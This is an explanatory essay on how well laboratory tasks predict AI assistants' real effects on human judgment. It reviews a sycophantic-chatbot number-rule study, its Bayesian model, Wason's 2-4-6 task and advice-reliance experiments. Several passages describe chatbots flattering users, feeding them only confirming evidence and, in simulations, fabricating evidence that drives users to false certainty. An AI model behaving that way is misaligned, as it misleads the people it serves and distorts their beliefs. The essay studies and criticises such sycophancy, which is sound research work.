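# How well laboratory reasoning tasks predict AI's real-world effects on human judgment

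## What it means for a laboratory task to predict real effects

Researchers often use laboratory tasks to study how AI assistants affect human judgment. These are short, controlled exercises in which the researcher sets both the question and the AI's behaviour. The participants are usually paid volunteers working online. They might look for a hidden number rule, for instance, or make a forecast after reading an AI's advice. Outside the laboratory, people bring their own questions to deployed assistants, which are chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude that the public or a workforce uses. Field data come from people using an assistant for their own purposes, whether a researcher only observes them or runs an experiment on them. How well laboratory results predict field data depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "predict" means.

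*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or supply support for what the user already thinks. In its experiment, 557 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, tried to guess a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers while talking to a chatbot. The median participant took 5.4 minutes, and the pay was $1.10. Participants with an unmodified chatbot seldom found the rule but became slightly more confident in their guesses. In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, Gary Marcus concluded from this result that "essentially anyone who uses a chatbot is at risk." OpenAI says ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese trade-news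 item from December 2026 that relays a Bloomberg report.

Marcus may be right, but we cannot conclude that from the number game without further assumptions, because its volunteers, chatbot, question and surroundings all differ from the case he has in mind. These differences matter more than the small sample, since a poll of a thousand randomly chosen people can describe a country. Batista and Griffiths are more careful in places. They call the task abstract and low-stakes, and they leave open whether the same thing happens with political or social beliefs, although their conclusion refers to users in general.

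### Why researchers use such tasks

The rule in the number game was that all three numbers must be even, so anyone can mark a final guess as right or wrong. When somebody asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, nobody knows the right answer, and a researcher who reads the conversation can't easily tell good support from flattery.

The other big advantage of laboratory tasks is random assignment. People who spend hours discussing their theories with a chatbot probably differed from other people before they started, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users can't separate the chatbot's effects from those earlier differences. In a laboratory, the researcher assigns chatbots at random, so the groups differ only by chance in everything else. The treatment effect is how much one condition changes an outcome, on average, compared with another. Laboratory experiments are also cheap, since paying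 557 volunteers $1.10 each costs about $613.

A laboratory task can also be defended as a test of a theory. Batista and Griffiths first worked out mathematically what a rational learner would come to believe if the examples it saw always came from its own hypothesis, and then built a game in which that prediction could fail. The game doesn't need to resemble daily life to test the prediction, because the theory is the basis for generalising. This seems a reasonable way to do science, but someone still has to show that ordinary conversations with chatbots meet the theory's assumptions.

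A treatment effect always depends on the comparison. All five groups in the number-rule study talked to a chatbot, so the study had no group that did the same task without AI (a no-AI control). Its data can therefore show that one chatbot behavior is worse than another, but not that people do worse with a chatbot than alone. The rise in confidence with the unmodified chatbot has the same weakness, because it is a change from the first round to the third within one group, and people might grow surer over three rounds of any guessing game. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for experiments on what AI access does to people, warns that even when a study has a no-AI control, members of that group may use an AI without telling the researchers.

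That rise in confidence was 5.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. To compare it with results from other tasks, researchers divide it by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies. The volunteers' changes in confidence had an SD of 22.7 points, so the rise was 0.24 SD. In a more uniform group, with an SD of 10.8 points, the same rise would be 0.5 SD. Two studies can therefore find the same rise in points but different effects in SD units.

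Batista and Griffiths also preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected the data. They report two departures from the plan. They recovered partial answers from people who had not finished, instead of excluding those people, and they used a different statistical test. Readers can judge those choices because the plan is public. Preregistration makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after the fact, but it doesn't affect whether a result holds for people outside the study.

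### Construct, external and ecological validity

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel works through the missing premises with a cup of coffee in *Three Faces of Validity* (2021). Suppose 400 students from one dormitory drink either dark roast or decaf at 7 p.m., by random assignment, and motion sensors register 20% more movement between 2 and 4 a.m. among those who had the dark roast. The experiment has internal validity: the difference in movement really came from the difference in drinks. In symbols, it establishes

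p(B | A and C) > p(B | not-A and C),

where A is whatever differed between the cups, B is whatever the sensors picked up, and C is the exact conditions of that night. The headline that one would like to write is that caffeine after dinner disturbs students' sleep, which is a different statement:

p(β | α and γ) > p(β | not-α and γ),

with α for caffeine, β for disturbed sleep and γ for ordinary student life. Each replacement of a Latin letter by a Greek one needs its own argument. Tannins might have done the work instead of caffeine. The students might have moved their legs more without sleeping any worse. Or a recent earthquake might have left them unusually excitable, so that coffee would not have bothered them in another month.

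Construct validity covers the first two replacements, A by α and B by β. The term usually applies to measures, which have construct validity if they capture what they are named after. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors, the social scientists Kevin Esterling and David Brady, apply it to causes as well. Both uses matter for the number game. Batista and Griffiths attribute the damage to a chatbot that picks examples to fit the volunteer's guess. The construct validity of this cause depends on whether "sycophancy" is the right name for it, since the same word covers a chatbot that praises somebody's business plan. Interpreting a higher number on a confidence scale as "overconfidence" also raises a question of construct validity, because a volunteer who guessed "increases by two" and then saw only sequences that increase by two had some reason to feel surer.

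External validity, the step from C to γ, concerns whether an effect found in one study holds for other people, AI systems, outcomes and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists short artificial tasks and rapidly changing AI systems among the threats to it, and advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. This rule is strict, and people who have to make decisions soon will break it, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on those who claim that an effect generalizes.

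The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" in the middle of the twentieth century for the correlation between a cue and what it indicates, as Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) recount in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*. Their companion piece, *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* (2020), gives the example of someone guessing a stranger's age from hair colour, skin and posture. The ecological validity of grey hair is its correlation with actual age in the world where the observer lives. It is a property of the cue and doesn't depend on any experiment. Brunswik complained that laboratories distort such correlations. In the rat experiments of his day, food was always behind the black door, so door colour predicted its location perfectly, as cues rarely do in nature.

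Most researchers now use "ecological validity" to mean how closely a task resembles the situations it is supposed to represent. The two senses are easily confused. *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset* (Hentona, Baba and colleagues, 2024) defines ecological validity as Brunswik's correlation, then in the next sentence equates it with the applicability of experimental results to daily life. From here on, the term means only resemblance. Brunswik's worry still applies to AI advice, though. If a researcher scripts an AI to be wrong half the time in the same assured tone, tone no longer indicates accuracy, and volunteers who trust it will look more foolish than they might with an assistant whose tone gives some indication of accuracy.

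Holleman and colleagues would rather drop the modern sense of "ecological validity", because critics can say that almost any experiment lacks it without saying what the experiment should have resembled. The criticism is fair, and it applies to "real use", which is too vague a target. A student checking homework and a lonely person talking through the night are both real users, and a task might resemble one case but not the other. Brunswik's remedy was to define the target situations first and then sample tasks from them, as a pollster samples people. Resemblance doesn't guarantee that a task will predict real effects, and a task can be informative without it. An optician's letter chart looks little like a road at night, but it gives some indication of who will struggle to read the signs.

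### Direction, ranking and size

A laboratory task can predict the direction, ranking or size of effects in real-world use. It predicts direction if it correctly shows whether an assistant makes people more or less overconfident. It predicts ranking if the condition or AI system with the largest effect in the laboratory also has the largest effect in use. Collins's *Validity* covers direction and size, noting that external validity may require only that the causal connection recurs, or also that its magnitude does. Ranking deserves separate treatment because a company choosing between two versions of a model needs to know little else.

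The invented figures below show the effect of three assistants on overconfidence in the field and on three imaginary laboratory tasks. Effects are in SD units, relative to a no-AI control.

| | Field | Exaggerating task | Scrambling task | Shifted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Assistant B | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Assistant C | +0.20 | +0.80 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
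| Average | +0.12 | +0.47 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| Direction right? | | yes | yes | only for C |
| Ranking right? | | yes | no | yes |
| Size right? | | no, four times too large | only on average | no |

The exaggerating task overstates harm by a factor of four, but it correctly identifies the worst assistant, and once someone has measured that factor, dividing by four corrects the estimates. The scrambling task gets the average exactly right but would lead a company to release the most harmful of the three assistants. The shifted task puts every assistant 0.15 too low, as might happen if something in the laboratory had made the control group unusually overconfident. It clears two assistants that do harm in the field, but it preserves the assistants' order and the distances between them. The three kinds of success therefore can't be ranked so that achieving one guarantees achieving those below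 it.

A random guess gets the direction of a single effect right half the time and the order of three assistants right one time in six. If a laboratory finding matches the field result only in direction, and for only one system, the match is very weak evidence that the task predicts real effects.

Public claims often go further than the evidence behind them supports. Marcus's sentence is true only if the effect has the same direction for practically all users. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, a United Nations University article, repeats an argument, from a theoretical paper on chatbots and delusions, that even if only a fraction of a percent of users spiral into delusion, millions of people are affected at the present scale of use. This claim depends on the size of the fraction. A quarter of one percent of 1.2 billion is three million, but a fortieth of one percent is 300,000, and the correct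 fraction cannot be determined from a model of an idealised user.

### Where the gap comes from

A difference between a laboratory effect and a field effect has five possible sources. Four come from the usual list for external validity (the people, the AI system, the outcome measured, and the setting), and the fifth is measurement error in the laboratory. For assistant B on the exaggerating task, the laboratory effect is 0.40 and the field effect is 0.10. Correcting for one source after another might lower the laboratory figure to 0.35 with better measurement, 0.30 with a sample of actual users, 0.25 with the current version of the assistant, 0.15 with an outcome that matters to people, and 0.10 with an ordinary setting. The steps always add up to the whole gap, but the size of each can depend on their order because the sources interact. For example, experienced users may recognize an older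 model's flattery but still be swayed by a newer model's.

The number-rule study has two visible weaknesses in measurement. An AI model marked the final guesses as right or wrong, and volunteers dropped out unevenly, with 16.1% of those who saw random number sequences giving no final confidence rating, against 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Marking a sample of answers by hand would reveal the model's errors. If the model marked 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right in every group, a true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as 16. To see how much drop-out could matter, researchers can calculate how the result would change if the missing people had all answered at one extreme or the other. Repeating the study exactly would show how much of the result was luck. Volunteers may also give the answers they think the researcher wants (a demand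 effect).

Batista and Griffiths' participants were 43 years old on average, and all had signed up to do studies for money. Such differences from the wider public matter only if the effect varies with them. A researcher can check this by giving the same task to a broader sample, or by comparing groups within the original sample, such as people who use AI daily and people who rarely use it. If the effects match, that difference between the samples or groups doesn't contribute to the gap between laboratory and real-world effects. Unrecorded traits remain a problem, especially whatever leads some people to discuss their convictions with a chatbot.

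To check whether a result holds for another AI system, researchers can repeat the task with similar people on a different model or on the deployed assistant itself. A system's name does not fully describe what volunteers received. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, point out that generative AI produces varied outputs even for identical inputs, so two people in the same condition can get noticeably different treatment. Some researchers prevent this by preparing the AI's answers in advance, which makes the task less realistic. In either case, researchers can save the transcripts, score how much agreement or flattery each volunteer received, and compare that with transcripts from ordinary use.

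People can change a confidence rating without consequence, but acting on a belief can lose them money or a friendship. Researchers can test whether this difference matters by recording both ratings and actions in the same people, for example by asking for a rating and then offering a bet on it. If an assistant changes people's ratings but not their bets, the laboratory effect may be real and still be a poor predictor of how they act.

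Laboratory and field results can differ even with the same people, treatments and outcomes, because the experimental setting changes what people attend to. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) makes this argument about survey experiments. Someone who has only a number game and a chatbot on the screen will notice the chatbot's hints. At home, the same person might half-read the answer while cooking, or might have cared about the question for years. To isolate the effect of setting, a researcher would have to vary only the surroundings, for example by randomly assigning people either to a question of their own or to one the researcher supplies. Few studies can do that. More often, researchers adjust for differences in the people, the AI and the outcome as well as they can and attribute the remaining gap to the setting, so any errors in those adjustments are also counted as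 effects of the setting.

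## Rule-discovery experiments

Batista and Griffiths adapted their number game from a puzzle that psychologists have used since 1960. Their changes affect what the results mean.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology undergraduates a rule-discovery puzzle, one at a time. The experimenter told each student that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 obeyed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The student wrote down other sets of three numbers (triples), with a reason for each, and after each triple the experimenter said whether it obeyed the rule. Students could try as many triples as they liked but were told to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, the experimenter said so, and they continued until they found the right one, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

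One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fit the experimenter's rule, so she announced that each number was two more than the last. The rule was actually any three numbers in increasing order. Her triples couldn't have revealed the mistake, because every triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order. Trying 6-4-2 wouldn't have helped either, because the experimenter would have said "no", as she would have expected. She needed a triple that broke her rule and still got a "yes", such as 1-2-3.

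Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight triples on average, and the 22 had tried fewer than four. Wason also calculated the ratio of triples that conflicted with a student's stated reasons to triples that fitted them. It averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. After the experimenter rejected a rule, the student's next triple still fitted that rule more than half the time, and some students announced the same rule again in different words. Wason thought this resembled magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on its wording.

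Still, 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule, as Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Failing to Falsify*. Ten of them did so on their second announcement, after the experimenter had said "wrong" once. Wason pointed out that in real life no authority tells people whether their inferences are right.

### When testing what you expect makes sense

The task became a standard illustration of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this diagnosis too harsh. They distinguish positive tests, in which people try a case they expect to fit the rule, from negative tests, in which people try a case they expect not to fit. People mostly run positive tests, and Klayman and Ha list several later rule-discovery studies with the same result. But a positive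 test can still show that a person's hypothesis is wrong, if the case turns out not to fit the rule.

Which tests can refute a guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Suppose the guess is "increasing by two". If the true rule is "increasing", as in Wason's task, every sequence that fits the guess also fits the rule, so positive tests can never refute it. If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", the guess is too broad, and only positive tests can refute it, such as 1-3-5, which gets a "no". If the true rule is "three even numbers", the guess and the rule partly overlap, and both kinds of test can refute the guess. The positive test 1-3-5 gets an unexpected "no", and the negative test 4-6-2 gets an unexpected "yes".

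Someone who doesn't know which situation they are in can still estimate which test is more likely to expose an error. Let *p* be the share of all cases that have the property of interest, and suppose that the guess covers about the same share. Then

chance that a positive test refutes the guess = (1 − *p*) / *p* × chance that a negative test refutes it.

For a disease that affects 1% of people, the multiplier is 99. In a population of 100,000, 1,000 people have the disease. Suppose a doctor's theory about risk factors also picks out 1,000 people, of whom 500 are ill. The theory then produces 500 false alarms and misses 500 patients. If the doctor examines someone in the risk group, the chance of finding a false alarm is one in two. If the doctor examines one of the 99,000 people outside it, the chance of finding a missed patient is about one in 200. When something is rare and a theory picks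 out about as many cases as there really are, testing cases where you expect to find it is the better way to discover that the theory is wrong.

Later mathematical work supports this. *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy* (Navarro and Perfors, 2011) shows that positive testing is near optimal when each candidate rule covers less than half of the possible cases, even if the learner has no list of the candidates. *Seeking Confirmation Is Rational for Deterministic Hypotheses* (Austerweil and Griffiths, 2011) proves that positive testing is optimal when each hypothesis makes a single prediction about the next event in a sequence. Griffiths also co-wrote the chatbot study, which explains why that study doesn't present its volunteers' reasoning as the problem.

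Wason's students did badly partly because he had chosen a rule broad enough to include all the obvious guesses. Small changes in presentation also matter. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues in which the experimenter sorted triples into "DAX" and "MED" instead of answering "yes" or "no". The underlying rule was the same, but people did much better. They ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated MED as a second rule to discover and ran positive tests on that as well. Researchers therefore have a lot of control over how badly people do in a rule-discovery task. Failure rates in such a task are a poor guide to how often people go wrong elsewhere, although comparisons between groups doing the same task can still be informative.

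### The version with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths used the rule "all three numbers must be even", which is Klayman and Ha's own example of overlap. Someone who guessed "increasing by two" and could choose which triples to test might well have tried 1-3-5 and learned that they were wrong. Volunteers in the study couldn't do this, because a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied all the triples. It presented only triples that obeyed the true rule, so volunteers never saw an odd number and never got a "no". Only an even triple that broke their guess could refute it. The design thus recreated the problem in Wason's task, which this rule would otherwise have let volunteers avoid.

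The game had three rounds. Everyone saw 2-4-6 in the first round, wrote down a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot then presented a new triple, and the volunteer guessed and rated again. After one more round the game ended, so the final guess rested on 2-4-6 and just two triples from the chatbot. Nobody told the volunteers along the way whether their guesses were right. Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned them to five versions of the chatbot:

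| Version | How it chose triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Rule disconfirming | To break the guess, e.g. 2-8-14 for "increases by two" | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | No instructions about triples, but instructions to praise and validate | 11.8% | shown only in a graph |
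| Rule confirming | To fit the guess, e.g. 8-10-12 for "increases by two" | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | No instructions beyond running the game | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Batista and Griffiths concluded that an ordinary chatbot behaves like one instructed to confirm the user's guess, and that both chatbots make users less likely to discover the rule and inflate their confidence.

Flattery doesn't seem to have made the rule harder to find. The agreeable chatbot had instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct, yet twice as many of its users found the rule as in the default group. The groups had only about 100 people each, so this difference could be due to chance. If the default chatbot did harm, it was probably through its choice of examples. That is narrower than what most people mean by sycophancy, and a company could train a model to flatter less without changing how it chooses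 examples.

The disconfirming chatbot did half as well as the random list, which is surprising if contradiction is the remedy for confirmation. The likely reason is that 2-8-14 refutes "increases by two" but still goes up in equal steps. A volunteer could move to "increases by the same amount" and then have one round left. A random triple such as 40-12-26 also refutes that guess and "increasing", leaving evenness as one of the few things the examples have in common.

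### Why a rational person could be misled

Batista and Griffiths derived their prediction from the behaviour of an ideal Bayesian learner, who shifts belief towards whichever rules made the observed examples more likely. In a simple case with only two possible rules, rule A fits 10 triples, and rule B fits those 10 and 90 others. The learner initially considers the rules equally likely and assumes that examples are drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the triples that fit the true rule.

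The first example, 2-4-6, fits both rules. It had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under A and a 1 in 100 chance under B, so it favours A by ten to one and raises belief in A from 1/2 to 10/11. This inference is sensible because an example generated under B would be unlikely to fit A as well.

The learner now states a guess, and a sycophantic chatbot draws the next triple from those that fit it. If the guess is A, the new triple again favours A by ten to one, and the learner's belief in A rises to 100/101. If the true rule is B, the learner has become more confident in a false rule even though every example was true. An unbiased chatbot would have drawn from all 100 of B's triples. Each draw would have had a 90% chance of falling outside A and refuting it, so A would have had only a 1% chance of surviving two draws.

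The same process leaves a whole population of learners where it began, provided that they state each rule as often as they believe it. Of 110 learners with a belief of 10/11 in A, 100 state A and 10 state B. The 100 all see a triple that fits A. Of the 10 who state B, one can expect to see a triple that also fits A, and nine to see a triple that refutes it. So 101 learners finish with a belief of 100/101 in A, and nine finish with a belief of zero. The average is

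(101 × 100/101 + 9 × 0) / 110 = 100/110 = 10/11,

exactly as before. Meanwhile, the average learner's belief in whichever rule they now favour has risen from 10/11 to 109/110. They have become much surer and, as a group, have learned nothing. The sums would come out the same if A were true, because the truth never enters into them.

The general proof works the same way. Write p(h) for the learner's current belief in a rule h, p(d | h) for the chance of a new example d under that rule, and m(d) for the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all rules. By Bayes' theorem, the learner's new belief in h after seeing d is p(d | h) × p(h) / m(d). The chatbot draws its example from the stated guess, and the learner states each guess with a probability equal to their belief in it, so the chance that d appears is also m(d). The average new belief is therefore

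sum over d of m(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / m(d)] = p(h) × sum over d of p(d | h) = p(h).

The chatbot supplies exactly the mixture of examples that the learner expected. An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the world instead, and as they accumulate, the learner grows more confident in the rule that predicts them best. If the true rule is among those the learner is considering, the learner ends up certain of it.

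The model assumes that learners sample from their beliefs when they state a rule. If all 110 learners had instead stated the rule they thought more likely, they would all have stated A and finished at 100/101. Average belief in A would then have risen, taking the group further from the truth if B was the true rule. Real volunteers may well report their best guess, so we shouldn't expect to see exactly the model's "no progress" result in them.

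The learner also has to treat the chatbot's examples as random draws from the truth. Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, found that people draw different conclusions from the same examples depending on whether they think a helpful communicator chose them or they came up at random. A volunteer in the number game could reasonably have assumed that the chatbot was choosing examples to help them find the rule. A helpful communicator who knew that the rule was "all even" wouldn't keep showing triples that go up by two, so this volunteer would have had even more reason to believe in "increases by two" than one who thought the examples were random. A volunteer who suspected the chatbot of echoing their guess would have had hardly any reason to believe it.

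The experiment also differs from the mathematical model, in which the chatbot draws any example that fits the guess, whether or not it fits the true rule. For the guess "increases by two", the model's chatbot would sometimes falsely present 1-3-5 as an example of the rule. The rule-confirming chatbot in the experiment had to give examples that fit both the guess and the true rule, so it could mislead only through its choice of examples.

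In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who starts undecided on a yes-or-no question and states an opinion in each round. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and chooses what to report. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always told users what they wanted to hear and could make evidence up. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence made it rarer but didn't eliminate it. Giving the user a correct understanding of how the chatbot might flatter them didn't eliminate it either.

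No people took part in these simulations, and Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The simulations do show that selective truth-telling is enough in principle, and Batista and Griffiths ran their experiment to test whether it is enough in practice.

### How strong the evidence is

The effects on confidence are large and match the plan Batista and Griffiths preregistered. Confidence rose when the chatbot's triples fitted the participant's guess and fell when they broke it (p < .001). Almost anyone would have predicted this direction, with or without the mathematics. The small rises are harder to compare with the huge fall, because the scale stops at 100. Average confidence in the random-sequence group fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at 56.8 or higher. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the other groups presumably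 started at about the same level and could have risen by at most about 43 points on average.

The evidence on discovery is weaker. Batista and Griffiths preregistered a comparison between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, which is the most direct test of the theory. The difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = .143). They also predicted that fewer people would find the rule with the default chatbot than with the disconfirming one. Fewer did, by 8.2 points (p = .043, one-sided), but the two-sided 95% confidence interval just includes zero. In groups of about 100, roughly six people found the rule with the default chatbot and fourteen with the disconfirming one.

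The headline result was that people discovered the rule five times as often with random triples as with the default chatbot. This comparison was exploratory and not preregistered, which calls for some suspicion, but the difference was 23.6 points (confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0), too large for luck to be a plausible explanation. The meaning of the difference is less clear. The random triples gave people an unbiased sample of the truth, which hardly anyone has when thinking something over alone, so the comparison shows how far the default chatbot falls short of an ideal source of evidence.

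Batista and Griffiths base their claim that the default chatbot matched the confirming one partly on an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. They set the limit for discovery at 11.9 percentage points in either direction. That is very wide when the default rate is 5.9%, since with enough participants a group with a rate of 17% could pass as equivalent. Both preregistered differences described above, 5.7 and 8.2 points, are also smaller than the limit. The two chatbots may well have had similar effects, but this test would have missed differences that Batista and Griffiths treat as important elsewhere in the study.

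Uneven drop-out would probably not change these results much. Even if the 16.1% of the random-sequence group who gave no final confidence rating had all gone from 0 to 100, the largest rise possible, the group's average change would still have been about −32. If 16.1% of that group were also missing from the discovery data and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would drop from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the default rate.

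Marking errors could distort the fivefold ratio more, because it depends on so few correct answers in the default group. The preregistration named Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the marker, but Batista and Griffiths used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was cheaper and available through their university. If three of the roughly six answers Gemini marked correct in the default group were actually wrong, and it made no other mistakes, the true ratio would be nearer ten. If its only mistakes were instead to mark six correct answers in that group as wrong, the ratio would be about two and a half.

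It is also uncertain why the default chatbot did so badly. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a stated guess as a request for verification, or have learned in training that agreement earns good ratings. Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven language models play the student in Wason's task, with up to 45 turns to guess and test. With the standard instructions, all eleven proposed more triples that fitted their own guess than triples that broke it. Instructions to consider opposites, or to look for two rules at once, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. These games had no user to please, so a simpler explanation may be that models produce confirming examples out of habit. In the number game, the default chatbot might even have given everyone easy triples like 8-10-12 regardless of their guesses, which would have confirmed the most common guesses by coincidence. Batista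 and Griffiths could check whether the triples given to volunteers with unusual guesses fitted those guesses.

Marcus advised, based on this study, "Want to find truth? Go elsewhere," but the study had no control group working without AI, so it can't show whether people would do better that way. Wason's students can't stand in for that group, although six of 29 (21%) were right at their first announcement without AI. Wason's rule was different, and his successful students had tried eight triples of their own, whereas the volunteers saw only three and chose none of them.

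That last difference matters because Wason wanted to know whether people would choose experiments that could prove them wrong. In his task, "generating an instance corresponds to doing an experiment". Batista and Griffiths removed that choice, so their study measures what people infer from examples that someone else has selected. That is a good question, but the study can't show whether a chatbot makes people worse at testing their own ideas. A study that could show this would have to let volunteers propose triples, as Wason's students did, and give only some of them a chatbot to talk to.

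### Which conversations have this structure

The theory applies when a person states a hunch, the chatbot picks evidence to suit it, the person takes that evidence as a fair sample, and nothing else corrects them. This happens in some everyday conversations. Someone might tell a chatbot that they suspect a colleague is undermining them and ask what the warning signs are. The chatbot can list real warning signs that all fit the suspicion, without mentioning that most are just as common among colleagues who are only busy. Batista and Griffiths give the example of asking whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", and say that a chatbot is likely to agree as well if asked whether they are getting shorter. They also cite research on search engines in which people typed narrow queries such as "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would have given a fairer picture.

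Conversations about a private theory may come closest to these experiments, because the person often has no way to check the theory. Chandra and colleagues mention a man who came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. But such episodes can last for weeks, and the chatbot may say false things, so two game rounds with true examples model them poorly. The man also kept believing after he began to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, whereas the learner in Batista and Griffiths' model never becomes suspicious.

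Much ordinary chatbot use lacks the structure of these experiments. A programmer who asks for help with a bug can run the code and learn that a theory is wrong, just as Wason's participants learned it from the experimenter. Someone who asks which of two drugs causes more drowsiness, without saying which they suspect, gives the chatbot no hunch to follow. Users can also ask for the best argument against their view, which they couldn't do in the number game. And in creative work, as Batista and Griffiths acknowledge, following the user's idea is often right.

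Even when a user does state a hunch, a chatbot's reply usually contains more than one example. Three paragraphs about whether to move to another city can lean towards the user's preference and still mention the rent, whereas a triple only fits a guess or breaks it. Whether the extra information outweighs the slant depends on the question and the chatbot. It apparently did in the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), where talking to a measurably sycophantic AI brought people's choices closer together on average across 30 tasks.

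## Reasoning questions answered with AI advice

In Batista and Griffiths' number game, the chatbot supplied examples and people drew their own conclusions. Ordinary users more often ask for an answer and get one. To study what people do with such answers, researchers choose questions with one right answer, control whether the AI gives it, and record whether participants end up agreeing with the AI.

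### Measuring reliance

The design descends from the judge-advisor system, which psychologists developed in the 1990s to study advice between people. A participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and can then revise. The usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, define as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advisor's estimate − first estimate).

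A judge who first says 150, hears 163 and settles on 155 has moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, a weight of 0.38. Average weights are commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this tendency to favour one's own opinion egocentric discounting.

When a question has only two or three plausible answers, people can't move partway toward the AI's answer, so researchers count how often they switch to it. To do this, researchers need to know each person's initial answer. If they record only final answers, they can't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway.

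Some of these experiments use the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles that Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and participants must work out the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Each puzzle has one particular wrong answer that people are prone to give, so researchers can have the AI give that answer. The puzzles are now so familiar that some participants may remember the answers, which is partly why *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) calls for a new measure.

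### Right and wrong advice on trick questions

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who answered seven questions of this kind. Most participants could open ChatGPT (running the model GPT-4o) beside each question and use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The share of right answers was as follows:

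| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave report that in the first experiment, accuracy rose 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell 15 when it was wrong. People opened the chat on only a little more than half the questions, and both figures include the questions where they didn't. If having an unopened chat on the screen made no difference, the effects where people did open it were nearly twice as large, about +46 and −27 points. The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question. They did worse both with and without AI, but they still did much better when the AI's advice was right than when it was wrong.

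After opening the chat in the first experiment, people gave the AI's answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure overstates the AI's influence. People without AI got 54% of the questions wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer that the AI gave. Shaw and Nave didn't record what participants thought before they consulted the AI. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, because they compare randomly assigned groups.

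Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, but their experiments didn't observe scrutiny. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, made the usual mistake and found that ChatGPT agreed would count as having surrendered. Not checking may also have been sensible. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites results from 2023 in which ChatGPT-4 answered 96% of 150 new reflection questions correctly, compared with 38% for people, and reports that a newer AI system got 99% when choosing from four options. A participant who knew that chatbots are good at such puzzles had no particular reason to expect this one to be wrong half the time. Although the word "surrender" suggests otherwise, Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational.

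### Confidence and "I don't know"

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77% with AI and 65% without, although half of the AI's answers were wrong.

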